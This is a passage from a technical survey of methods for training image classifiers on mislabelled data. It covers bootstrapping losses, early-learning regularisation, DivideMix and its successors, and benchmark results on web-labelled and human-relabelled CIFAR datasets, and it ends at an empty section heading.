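In the worked example, bootstrapping weakens the wrong label but does not overrule it. The pull of 0.6 is still towards the recorded class, and once the predicted probability of that class passes 0.5, the hard target returns to 1. When the network predicts a different class from the label, the hard pull is β minus the probability it gives the recorded class, which is positive for any β of 0.5 or more. At the recommended β of 0.8, the network therefore takes longer to fit a wrong label, but the loss does not prevent it from doing so.

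The wrong label's remaining pull matters more as training goes on. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proved for a simple linear classifier that correct labels dominate the updates at first. Their pull then shrinks as the classifier learns them, while the pull of the wrong labels grows until the classifier memorises them. A correct label with a predicted probability of 0.95 pulls with a strength of only 0.05, and the wrong label in the example pulls twelve times as hard, even after the discount.

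Later comparisons found little benefit from a fixed weight. The table shows results from Liu and colleagues, *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning to Bootstrap for Combating Label Noise* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022). The last column gives the accuracy of each group's own method. Arazo and colleagues report accuracy at the final epoch, while Zhou and colleagues report it at the best epoch.

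| Experiment | Standard | Fixed-weight bootstrapping | Group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arazo and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 50% randomised | 55.9 | 56.4 | **65.0** |
| Arazo and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 80% randomised | 25.3 | 25.7 | **64.2** |
| Zhou and colleagues, CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 81.3 | 79.2 | **88.5** |
| Zhou and colleagues, CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 44.4 | 45.8 | **64.5** |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 81.88 | 82.23 | **89.15** |
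| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-100, symmetric 60% | 37.41 | 34.68 | **59.28** |

In these six experiments, the fixed weight changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction. Lowering β would discount wrong labels more heavily, but it would also discount correct labels whenever the network is mistaken. Reed and colleagues warned that too much scepticism could produce a "delusional agent". The network's own errors become its targets, which is confirmation bias again. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on pseudo-labels (the network's own top predictions), accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise was 55.7%, compared with 59.6% for standard training. They also found that the best β changed with the noise rate, so no single value is best for every dataset.

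### A separate weight for each example

Arazo and colleagues weighted each example according to its loss. After every epoch, they fitted two overlapping distributions to the losses, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels, and used them to calculate the probability w that an example belongs to the high-loss group. The recorded label gets a weight of 1 − w and the prediction gets w. If w is 0.9 in the worked example, the hard target for class 1 is 0.1 and the pull is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The update therefore moves away from the recorded label, which could never happen with a fixed β of 0.8.

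With 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised (ε = 0.72), this raised final accuracy from 25.7% to 64.2%. The soft version reached only 27.8%, possibly because a soft target, if the code treats it as a constant, can shrink the gradient towards a wrong label but not reverse it. Arazo and colleagues also added mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and reached 86.6%, compared with 46.7% for mixup alone.

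When most labels are suspect, most targets come from the network's own predictions, so it can lower the loss by predicting the same class for everything. Arazo and colleagues combined bootstrapping with mixup and, to prevent this, added a penalty that keeps the average prediction close to an even split between the classes. An even split suits CIFAR-10 but would be wrong for a dataset with rare classes. Even with the penalty, accuracy collapsed to 9.9%, about chance, when they randomised 90% of the labels, and they had to modify the method to reach 68.7%. The loss-based weights also worked less well on Clothing1M, where a pretrained network fitted the noisy labels within one epoch, and by then the losses no longer separated correct labels from wrong ones.

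Zhou and colleagues' method, L2B, sets the weights using a small set of correctly labelled images (1,000 for CIFAR). Each example has one weight for the loss on its recorded label and another for the loss on its pseudo-label. At every step, L2B makes a trial update and checks whether lowering each of these losses would also lower the loss on the correctly labelled images. It gives more weight to the losses for which this is true and no weight to any that would have the opposite effect. L2B then repeats the update with the new weights.

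The two weights need not sum to one, so L2B can ignore an example if neither label helps. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, the full method reached 67.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 57.5% without the pseudo-labels and to 59.1% when the weights had to sum to one. The comparison with fixed-weight bootstrapping is uneven because only L2B uses clean images. But GLC, which also used clean data, scored only 62.1% on the same task, so the clean images do not explain the whole advantage.

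*LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026), a recent descendant of this approach, needs no clean images. It gives each example a trust weight that starts at 1 and changes by gradient descent along with the network. Trust falls when the loss on the recorded label exceeds the entropy of the prediction, and otherwise tends to rise. In the worked example, the loss is 1.61 and the entropy is 0.50, so trust falls. With two classes, the loss exceeds the entropy exactly when the network gives the recorded label a probability below one half.

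LiNC treats the prediction in the target as a constant, so at first a low trust weight only reduces an example's influence. After five epochs, LiNC sorts the examples by trust into noisy, ambiguous and clean groups. For the next five epochs it trains the noisy group towards the network's probabilities, then replaces that group's labels with the network's top predictions. It keeps the recorded labels for the ambiguous group, because disagreement with a diagnosis may mean that the case is hard rather than that the label is wrong. When Moturu and colleagues tried sorting into two groups, the method overwrote many correct labels.

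On ten medical image datasets with 50% symmetric noise, LiNC improved final accuracy by about 8 to 32 points. At each method's best epoch, though, the difference was below one point on six datasets and 3.6 to 5.3 points on the other four. Its main benefit, as with co-teaching, was preventing accuracy from declining late in training. The experiments used only symmetric noise, so they do not test whether the ambiguous group protects correct labels when errors are concentrated in hard cases.

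### Averages of past predictions

A network's latest prediction may reflect a label it has begun to memorise. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the predictions for each example, which changes more slowly and preserves some of what the network learned early in training. For symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, each new average is 70% the old average and 30% the latest prediction.

Averaging alone does not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues used the averages as extra cross-entropy targets, the network fitted its early guesses, right or wrong, and eventually memorised the wrong labels anyway. Their method, early-learning regularisation (ELR), leaves the recorded labels unchanged and adds a different term to the loss:

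λ log(1 − Σₖ pₖ tₖ),

where t is the running average and λ sets the strength of the term. The sum is large when the prediction and the average favour the same class, and the logarithm then becomes strongly negative, which lowers the loss.

Suppose the average for class 1 in the worked example is 0.1 and λ = 3, the value Liu and colleagues chose for this kind of noise. The recorded label pulls upwards with a strength of 0.8, and the new term pulls downwards with about 1.48, so the network moves away from the label. The term also keeps correct labels influential. If the network gives a correct label 0.99 and the average is 0.95, cross-entropy pulls with a strength of only 0.01, but ELR adds about 0.45. The term would also reinforce an early mistake, so the method depends on the first predictions being mostly right.

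ELR also did well against class-dependent noise, reaching 90.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 40% asymmetric noise, compared with 81.21% for fixed-weight bootstrapping. The averaging was essential, since at 60% symmetric noise accuracy fell from 86.12% to 38% when Liu and colleagues used only the latest prediction.

*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) corrects each label by mixing the recorded label with several successive past predictions, using weights learned on validation data. The paper proves that the best mixture has an expected error no higher than that of the recorded label or any single prediction, since a mixture can put all its weight on one of them. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the validation data used to find the weights.

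Liu and colleagues also tested a larger version, ELR+, in which each of two networks supplies the averages for the other, much as co-teaching's networks exchange examples. ELR+ also adds mixup and a running average of each network's parameters. With both additions, using a second network raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.04% to 93.68% at 40% symmetric noise and from 87.23% to 88.62% at 80%. Mixup contributed much more at 80% noise, where a single network with parameter averaging but no mixup reached only 76.50%. DivideMix, which also uses two networks and mixup, achieved similar accuracy by treating suspect examples as unlabelled.

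## How does DivideMix learn from examples whose labels it distrusts?

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) discards the labels that look wrong but keeps the images as unlabelled data. Co-teaching discards the images too, which wastes information, because a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" still shows what dogs look like. DivideMix trains on these images using techniques from semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples.

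### How unlabelled images can help

Semi-supervised learning gives each unlabelled image a pseudo-label based on the network's predictions. Training on pseudo-labels alone would risk confirmation bias, so the usual methods add requirements that a good classifier should meet regardless of the true label.

Consistency regularisation penalises a network for changing its prediction when the image changes in a way that does not affect the class. A photo of a dog still shows a dog after a small crop or a mirror flip, so the predictions for the two versions should match, which can be checked without a label.

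Sharpening makes a prediction more confident before it becomes a target. It raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. The power is 1 divided by a constant called the temperature, so a temperature of 0.5 means squaring. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their targets in the same proportions. A picture that is 70% dog and 30% fish gets a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "fish". The network sees a new blend each time, which makes individual labels harder to memorise.

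*MixMatch* (Berthelot et al., 2019) combined these techniques. For each unlabelled image, it averages the network's predictions over several altered versions, sharpens the average and uses the result as the target for every version. It then applies mixup to the labelled and unlabelled images together. The loss is cross-entropy for the labelled images and squared error for the unlabelled ones. The squared error between two sets of probabilities can never exceed 2, while cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a wrong guess for an unlabelled image can add only a limited amount to the loss. MixMatch assumes that its labels are correct, and DivideMix adapts it to labels that may be wrong.

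### Dividing the data by loss

DivideMix first trains two networks in the ordinary way on all the recorded labels. This warm-up lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. By the end, correct labels should tend to have smaller losses than wrong ones, as in co-teaching.

At the start of each later epoch, both networks compute their loss on every training example. DivideMix then fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to each network's losses. This model treats the losses as draws from two overlapping bell curves, and the fitting procedure estimates the mean, the spread and the share of examples for each curve. The probability that a label is clean is the probability that its loss came from the curve with the smaller mean:

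w = a₁N₁(ℓ) / [a₁N₁(ℓ) + a₂N₂(ℓ)],

where ℓ is the loss, N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the low-loss and high-loss curves at ℓ, and a₁ and a₂ are their shares of the examples. (In the method of Arazo and colleagues, w stood for the opposite, the probability that the loss belonged to the high group.)

Suppose the low-loss curve has 60% of the examples, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the high-loss curve has 40%, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The two dogs from the co-teaching example had losses of 0.36 with the label "dog" and 1.90 with the label "cat", so their clean probabilities are 0.99 and almost 0. A third dog, photographed from behind, is also labelled "cat". The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.37, so the loss is 1.0 and the clean probability w is 0.62.

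Examples with w of at least 0.5 form the labelled set, and the rest lose their labels for that epoch. (Li and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.6 when 90% of the labels were randomised.) The first and third dogs keep their labels, so one wrong label stays in the labelled set. The division does not require a noise rate in advance, because the mixture estimates how many examples belong to each group. It also covers the whole dataset rather than one batch at a time. An example that loses its label in one epoch can regain it in the next.

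Each network trains on the division of the data that the other network's losses produced, for the same reason as in co-teaching. The two networks also start from different random parameters and train on different batches and targets, which helps keep them from becoming identical.

### From recorded label to training target

The networks take turns to train while the other stays fixed. For an example in the labelled set, the network being trained makes predictions on two altered versions of the image and averages them into p. DivideMix then mixes the recorded label y with this prediction:

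refined target = w·y + (1 − w)·p.

Li and colleagues call this step co-refinement, because w comes from the other network. The formula is the soft bootstrapping target, except that each example has its own weight instead of the fixed β.

The third dog is wrongly labelled "cat" and has a w of 0.62. If the average prediction is 0.80 for "dog" and 0.20 for "cat", the refined target for "cat" is 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 0.20 = 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for "dog". Sharpening at a temperature of 0.5 then raises "cat" to 0.84 and lowers "dog" to 0.16. The target for the wrong label is still below its original 1, but sharpening has reversed part of the reduction.

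Refinement cannot overturn a label in the labelled set. Since w is at least 0.5 there, the recorded class gets at least half of the refined target, and sharpening does not change the order of the classes. DivideMix overrules a label only by moving the example to the unlabelled set, as it did with the second dog. For each such example, both networks predict the class of two altered versions, and DivideMix averages the four predictions, a step called co-guessing. If the first network gives 0.70 for "dog" and 0.15 for each of the other classes, and the second gives 0.80 and 0.10, the average for "dog" is 0.75. Sharpening raises this to 0.95, so the network is now trained to recognise the picture labelled "cat" as a dog.

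Next comes mixup. Each image gets a random partner from the combined labelled and unlabelled batch, and always keeps the larger share of the blend, about 64% on average with the CIFAR settings. The total loss is

L = L_X + λ_u·L_U + L_reg,

where L_X is the cross-entropy on the blends made from labelled images, L_U is the squared error on those made from unlabelled images, and λ_u sets the weight of the unlabelled part. L_reg is the even-split penalty that Arazo and colleagues also used. At test time, DivideMix averages the two networks' predictions.

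Li and colleagues chose λ_u with a small validation set, and the best value depended on the noise, even though DivideMix does not need to know ε to divide the data. On CIFAR-10 it was 0 with 20% of the labels randomised, 25 with 50% or 80%, and 50 with 90%. It was also 0 with 40% asymmetric noise. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 25 to 150. When λ_u was 0, the unlabelled images had no squared-error loss of their own and contributed mainly as mixup partners for the labelled ones.

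### Why class-dependent noise needs a confidence penalty

Under asymmetric noise, ordinary warm-up can leave the losses too similar for the mixture to separate clean examples from mislabelled ones. Li and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 labels only to those of similar classes, such as deer to horse and dog to cat. With 40% noise of this kind, the network overfitted within the ten warm-up epochs and became overconfident, so most examples had losses close to zero. This is probably because the errors follow a pattern. To fit dogs labelled "cat", the network only has to change how it treats two similar classes, whereas symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels over all ten.

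DivideMix addresses this by subtracting the entropy of the prediction from the cross-entropy loss during warm-up, which penalises certainty. With two classes, cross-entropy alone pushes the probability of the recorded label towards 1, whereas the penalised loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.78, where the cross-entropy is still 0.25. Training therefore pushes the losses less strongly towards zero, and they spread out enough for the mixture to fit two groups. Soft bootstrapping, by contrast, rewards certainty. DivideMix also favours certainty when it sharpens its targets, but only after it has made the first division.

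Arazo and colleagues had fitted beta distributions to the losses, but Li and colleagues found these too flat and unable to separate clean labels from wrong ones under asymmetric noise. DivideMix uses Gaussians instead, which can be narrow or wide to fit the losses.

### Results on synthetic noise

The table gives test accuracy averaged over the last ten epochs. Each noise level is the share of labels that Li and colleagues randomised. On CIFAR-10, 80% corresponds to ε = 0.72 and 90% to ε = 0.81.

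| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.7 | 26.1 | 16.8 | 8.8 |
| Fixed-weight bootstrapping | 82.9 | 26.8 | 17.0 | 8.9 |
| Co-teaching+ | 88.2 | 45.5 | 30.1 | 15.5 |
| Mixup alone | 92.3 | 46.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Arazo and colleagues | 93.8 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 47.6 |
| DivideMix | **95.7** | **92.9** | **75.4** | **59.6** |

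As with co-teaching, part of DivideMix's lead over standard training comes from measuring accuracy at the end of training. Standard training reached 62.9% at its best epoch on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels randomised, so early stopping would have closed more than half of the gap. The remaining gap of 30 points is far larger than co-teaching's typical advantage over early stopping. The method of Arazo and colleagues came closer to DivideMix, which beat it by about 2 points at the lowest noise level and 12 points on CIFAR-100.

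With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix finished with 92.1% test accuracy, compared with 72.3% for standard training and 88.6% for the best of the other methods tested.

Accuracy drops sharply once ε approaches 0.8. In a separate test, Li and colleagues excluded the true class from the random replacements, so that 80% noise meant ε = 0.8. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.8%, compared with 93.2% at ε = 0.72. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that 99% of the labels DivideMix kept were correct at 20% noise, 80% at 80% noise, and only 39% at 90% noise. Even at 20% noise, DivideMix removed about 15% of all the correct labels. Losing them did little harm, presumably because the networks could recover most of them.

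### Which parts do the work?

Li and colleagues also removed components one at a time. The figures below are for each version's best epoch.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 80% randomised | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DivideMix | 93.2 | 93.4 | 60.2 |
| Only one network's predictions at test time | 93.0 | 92.7 | 58.3 |
| Only one network throughout | 92.6 | 91.9 | 56.7 |
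| No label refinement | 93.0 | 87.7 | 58.7 |
| No input augmentation | 92.2 | 89.5 | 58.2 |
| One network with the original MixMatch | 89.7 | 86.5 | 55.3 |

The second network contributes surprisingly little. Under asymmetric noise, using only one network lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and about half of that loss came from no longer averaging two predictions at test time, a benefit any pair of networks would provide. Having each network divide the data for the other, which is meant to prevent confirmation bias, accounts for only 0.4 to 1.6 points in these three settings.

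Label refinement made almost no difference with 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, but it raised accuracy by 5.7 points under asymmetric noise. Li and colleagues say refinement helps at high noise rates because many wrong labels slip into the labelled set. This probably also explains the gain under asymmetric noise. If the network gives "cat" a substantial probability for a picture of a dog, the wrong label "cat" will have only a moderate loss. Refinement then weakens that label even though the division has accepted it.

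In the last row, one network divides the data and an unmodified MixMatch trains on the result. With 80% of the labels randomised, this version reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for standard training, so dividing the data and learning from the unlabelled part account for most of the improvement. Under asymmetric noise, it reached 86.5%, only 1.5 points above standard training. The later refinements therefore matter most for asymmetric noise, which more closely resembles human error. The asymmetric experiments set λ_u to 0, so the ablations do not show that a separate loss on unlabelled images helps in that setting.

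### What the method needs

DivideMix relies on many passes through the data. The CIFAR networks trained for 300 epochs, and DivideMix divided the data again in each epoch after the warm-up. Dividing the data took 17.2 seconds per epoch, and the training updates took 12.5 seconds. A full run on CIFAR-10 took 5.2 hours, compared with 4.3 hours for Co-teaching+. *Learning From Noisy Data With Robust Representation Learning* (2021) reports that DivideMix needs twice as much computation as its own method. A model that sees each example only once or twice would have little training left after learning the common patterns, so the division could correct few of its early mistakes.

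DivideMix also needs ways to alter an input without changing its label. It averages its predictions over altered versions of an input to make its guesses more reliable, and trains every version towards the same target to enforce consistency. Crops and mirror flips are safe for most photographs, though mirroring a letter or road sign may change its meaning. *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Nishi, Ding and colleagues, 2021) compared different alterations for methods that filter examples by loss and train on pseudo-labels, so the choice of alterations is something to tune. Li and colleagues left language tasks to future work. Safe alterations are harder to find for text, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

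Finally, DivideMix needs the losses to fall into two groups that correspond to correct and wrong labels, which is less likely when the errors are concentrated in difficult examples. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested DivideMix on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of noise at a rate of 40%. Standard training reached similar accuracy at its best epoch with symmetric noise (79.9%) and instance-dependent noise (78.9%). DivideMix reached 95.1% with symmetric noise but only 85.8% with instance-dependent noise, so its advantage over standard training fell from 15 points to 7.

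### Robust DivideMix

Zhang and colleagues designed label noise to defeat methods that treat low-loss examples as correctly labeled. They trained a network on clean data and recorded which wrong label would cause the largest loss for each image. They then assigned those wrong labels to the images where that loss was greatest, which tend to be clear pictures far from any class boundary. These wrong labels form clusters, and networks fitted them before the correct ones, so after five epochs the wrong labels had smaller losses. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped in this way, DivideMix reached 58.4% accuracy at its best epoch, no better than the 58.8% of standard training.

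Their alternative, Robust DivideMix, changes the first division. After the warm-up, it moves every label one step in the direction that increases the loss. The step adds the most weight to the classes to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so it can change a label's class only if the network assigns a very high probability to the recorded one. In this dataset, the labels with such high probabilities are mostly wrong, and their losses rise above those of the correct labels, so the mixture can then separate the two groups.

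In later epochs, Robust DivideMix returns to the unaltered labels but checks whether the losses still form two groups. It fits a Bayesian version of the Gaussian mixture, which converges slowly if one curve is enough to fit the data. If the fit does not converge within a set number of steps, the method keeps the previous division.

These changes raised accuracy from 58.4% to 86.7% on the adversarial labels and from 85.8% to 89.7% with 40% instance-dependent noise. However, Robust DivideMix did worse than the original with 40% asymmetric noise (86.9% against 94.2%) and with 80% symmetric noise (61.6% against 82.0%), so a user would need some idea of the type of noise before choosing between them. Human annotators do not pick their mistakes to mislead a network, so the adversarial test is better evidence of a weakness in the mixture than of the accuracy to expect in practice.

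### Later methods

Several successors try to improve the start of training, because the rest of DivideMix depends on the first division. *Combining Self-Supervised and Supervised Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that the warm-up can overfit when noise is extreme. *Contrast to Divide* starts with self-supervised training, in which the network learns from the images alone, so wrong labels cannot affect this stage.

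Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that DivideMix's pseudo-labels left many wrong labels uncorrected and that confirmation bias dominated training despite the second network. They also point out that discarding labels loses information when the noise depends on the class or the example. If annotators often label dogs as cats but never as ships, the wrong label "cat" is still evidence that the picture shows a dog, but DivideMix ignores it once the example enters the unlabelled set.

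DivideMix also guesses a class for every unlabelled image, including any that belong to none of the classes. Manifold DivideMix, which *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes, looks for such images separately. *PLReMix* (2024) keeps the refined and sharpened targets but fits its mixture model in two dimensions, so it no longer divides the examples by a single loss value. *SelectMix* (2025) changes the mixup step by choosing which examples to blend.

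*XMix* lists results for DivideMix and some of its main successors. UNICON selects examples uniformly across the classes, CrossSplit divides the data to limit memorisation, and ProMix is designed to use as many clean examples as possible. XMix is added to an existing method, in this paper either DivideMix or ProMix.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
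|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 93.2 | 76.0 | 91.7 | 31.5 |
| UNICON | 93.9 | 90.8 | 94.1 | 44.8 |
| CrossSplit | 95.4 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 52.4 |
| PLReMix | 95.1 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 50.2 |
| ProMix | 95.5 | 93.4 | **96.6** | 42.9 |
| XMix with DivideMix | 94.4 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 38.8 |
| XMix with ProMix | **96.3** | **95.9** | **96.6** | **68.0** |

The original paper reports 93.4% accuracy for DivideMix under asymmetric noise, so part of the apparent progress in that column comes from a lower baseline. The largest gains are at 90% noise. At 20% noise, DivideMix already reached 96.1% on CIFAR-10, and the best successor reached 97.8%.

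XMix compares images in the feature space of DINOv2, the pretrained network that Li and Wang also used. It finds the ten nearest neighbours of each image DivideMix has selected and adds those with the same recorded label to the labelled set. For the class with the fewest selected images, it searches twenty neighbours. It also replaces the networks' prediction for an unlabelled image with a weighted average of their predictions for its neighbours. On CIFAR-10 with 90% label noise, XMix's labelled set contained 99% of the correctly labelled images, compared with 77% for DivideMix, but the share of its labels that were correct fell from 39% to 26%. Accuracy still rose by 15 points, which suggests that under extreme noise it can be worth accepting more wrong labels to get more correct ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because DINOv2 had been trained on many other images. When SimCLR,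 an older self-supervised method, replaced DINOv2, accuracy was 87.2% rather than 91.2%, so roughly a quarter of the improvement came from DINOv2's stronger features.

*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) presents a method that doesn't relabel examples. It briefly trains three networks and ranks all the examples by loss in each. A wrongly labelled example tends to rank among the hardest in all three, while the rank of a correctly labelled example near a class boundary varies. The method then trains more often on the examples with unstable ranks. In their experiments, DivideMix matched its accuracy but took 4.8 times as long. The rankings also address the problem of hard examples more directly than a single loss can, although a correctly labelled picture with a high loss in every network would still look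 like a labelling error.

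## Do these methods work on real human labelling errors?

Most of the results so far come from datasets whose labels the researchers corrupted themselves. On naturally mislabelled images, the same methods usually beat ordinary training too. The gains vary widely, though, and some of the improvement has nothing to do with wrong labels.

### Labels from the web

These methods are usually tested on Clothing1M, which takes its labels from the text around each photograph, and WebVision, which has 2.4 million images from web searches for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. WebVision's estimated noise rate is about 20%, according to Li and Zhu. The errors in both datasets therefore come from web pages and search engines rather than from annotators who looked at each picture.

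On Clothing1M, Li and colleagues report 74.76% accuracy for DivideMix and 69.21% for standard training. The next-best method they list reached 73.49%, so DivideMix led by only 1.3 points. They copied the other figures from the original papers. DivideMix also trained on batches in which every recorded class appeared equally often, an advantage that some of the other methods lacked.

This balancing may explain part of the gain. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lists Clothing1M results and marks those that used balanced data or a balanced loss. Without balancing, standard training reached 67.2%, co-teaching 69.2% and Co-teaching+ 59.3%. Ordinary dropout with balancing, which doesn't try to find wrong labels, reached 72.8%, about three quarters of the way from standard training to DivideMix. The list has no result for dropout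 without balancing, so we can't tell from it how much of that improvement came from dropout and how much from balancing.

The lead on WebVision was much larger. DivideMix reached 77.32% on a subset of 50 classes, compared with 63.58% for co-teaching and 65.24% for the next best method. All the methods used the same type of network, but Li and colleagues again copied the other results from an earlier paper. Differences in training may therefore explain some of the 14-point gap with co-teaching. They also didn't include standard training or mixup alone in the comparison. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised, mixup alone came within half a point of DivideMix at its best epoch, though on CIFAR-100 it was almost ten points behind.

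Li and colleagues set λ_u, the weight of the loss on unlabelled images, to 0 on both web datasets, so these results provide little evidence about whether pseudo-labels help on real data.

ANIMAL-10N is closer to human annotation, because students labelled its pictures by eye. Chen and colleagues report accuracies of 79.4% for standard training, 81.3% for dropout and 82.2% for co-teaching. The co-teaching result comes from combining the predictions of two networks, which usually raises accuracy even on clean data. Only about 8% of the labels were wrong, so there was little lost accuracy to recover.

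### What happened when people relabelled CIFAR

A better test needs human errors and a trusted label for every image. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, created one by paying workers on Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100. (They are a different group from the one that introduced JoCoR.)

For CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled each image. Each task paid three cents for ten images and had a two-minute limit, and workers who completed more tasks than average got a bonus. Wei and colleagues rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, so the labels include careless mistakes as well as honest confusion. The noise rate depends heavily on such choices. CIFAR-10H, an earlier relabelling of the test images, had no time limit and excluded participants who did badly on easy pictures. Only about 5%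 of its labels are wrong.

In CIFAR-10N, 17% to 18% of a single worker's labels are wrong. A majority vote of the three workers who labelled each image lowers this to 9.03%. Wei and colleagues also made a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever at least one worker gave one, so 40.21% of its labels are wrong. The wrong labels in this set are real human mistakes, but no annotator makes them at that rate. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images and were all correct on 59.79%, so they all gave the same wrong label for only about 0.5%.

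CIFAR-100N has one worker's label per image. The worker first chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it. Of the final labels, 40.20% are wrong. A pilot had shown that voting helped less here than on CIFAR-10. Many workers did not know how a possum differs from a raccoon, for instance, and combining the labels of three such workers does not make up for that.

The errors differ from synthetic noise in several ways:

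- Workers preferred some classes to others. They used the label "man" more than 750 times in CIFAR-100N, although the class has 500 pictures, and "streetcar" only about 200 times.
- Most errors went to a few similar classes. Workers confused snakes and worms about 20% of the time. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one, which breaks the condition under which correct labels have the smaller loss.
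- Some "errors" were correct descriptions. A picture of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", and workers tended to call it "man".
- The errors depended on the picture. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters of similar appearance and found that the clusters had different patterns of error, far beyond what chance would produce.

In CIFAR-100N, this last test found no significant dependence on the picture for about half the classes. Wei and colleagues conclude that a transition matrix may be adequate for those classes. But with only 500 images per class, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

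### How the methods rank on human errors

Wei and colleagues also made a synthetic copy of each label set, with random errors drawn from the transition matrix of the human errors. The table gives test accuracy. "Loss correction" again refers to the method of Patrini and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9%) | CIFAR-10N, one worker (17%) | CIFAR-10N, worst (40%) | Synthetic copy of worst | CIFAR-100N (40%) |
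|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.77 | 85.02 | 77.69 | 86.69 | 55.50 |
| Loss correction | 88.24 | 86.88 | 79.79 | 86.87 | 57.01 |
| Label smoothing | 91.57 | 89.80 | 82.76 | 86.71 | 55.84 |
| Co-teaching | 91.20 | 90.33 | 83.83 | 85.74 | 60.37 |
| Co-teaching+ | 90.61 | 89.70 | 83.26 | 85.89 | 57.88 |
| JoCoR | 91.44 | 90.30 | 83.37 | 85.80 | 59.97 |
| ELR | 92.38 | 91.46 | 83.58 | 81.94 | 58.94 |
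| ELR+ | 94.83 | 94.43 | 91.09 | 87.38 | 66.72 |
| DivideMix | **95.01** | **95.16** | **92.56** | **93.55** | **71.13** |

Human errors hurt standard training more than random errors with the same matrix did, by nine points on the worst set. The difference for DivideMix was only one point, so its lead over standard training was larger on the human errors (15 points) than on the synthetic copy (7 points). Co-teaching was slightly worse than standard training on the synthetic copy but six points better on the human labels. On CIFAR-100N, the human and synthetic versions were about equally hard for most methods. These methods can therefore help with human errors, but a test on synthetic noise does not reliably predict by how much.

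Co-teaching, Co-teaching+ and JoCoR scored within a point of one another on all three CIFAR-10N sets. Label smoothing, which needs no second network or noise rate, did about as well on those sets but hardly helped on CIFAR-100N.

The top two places are less informative, because DivideMix and ELR+ ran with their own default settings while most of the other methods shared one training procedure. ELR+ uses the same basic loss as ELR but beat it by 7.5 points on the worst set, so the difference comes from its additions and other training details. When trained on the original clean labels, DivideMix reached 95.37% and standard training reached 92.92%, so about 2.5 points of DivideMix's lead don't come from handling label errors.

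Changing the training method helped more than collecting more labels. Using the majority vote took three times as many labels and improved standard training by about two points over its average on a single worker's labels. Co-teaching gained about five points using only the first worker's labels.

### Why a hard example looks like a mistake

Instance-dependent noise is difficult because the loss depends only on the probability the network gives the label. In the DivideMix section, the photo of a dog from behind had a loss of 1.0 with the wrong label "cat". A blurred photo of a dog with the correct label "dog" would have the same loss if the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.37, so no loss threshold could keep the blurred photo and drop the mislabelled one.

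An invented example shows how this affects small-loss selection. Suppose 80% of the pictures are clear, with 2% of their labels wrong, and 20% are ambiguous, with 40% of their labels wrong. The overall noise rate ε is then 9.6%, and a user who knew this would drop the 9.6% of examples with the largest losses. The wrong labels on clear pictures have the largest losses, so these are dropped first, and they make up 1.6% of the dataset. The other 8% comes from the ambiguous pictures. If the network gives similar probabilities to the plausible labels for these pictures, their losses are all similar and the choice among them is close to random.

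Selection then lowers the noise rate from 9.6% to 5.3%, but 40% of the labels on the remaining ambiguous pictures are still wrong. The share of ambiguous pictures falls from 20% to 13%, and most of the ambiguous pictures discarded had correct labels. The training set is now cleaner but easier, with fewer examples of the cases the network most needs to learn. If the same number of errors had fallen at random on clear pictures, selection could have removed nearly all of them.

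Training can make this worse, because if most pictures of a certain kind have the same wrong label, the network learns that label as a pattern and gives the correct labels low probability. In the CIFAR-10N experiments, networks became highly confident in wrong classes more readily with human labels than with the synthetic copy of those labels. Wei and colleagues attribute this to annotators mislabelling misleading or ambiguous images.

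### Text and pretrained models

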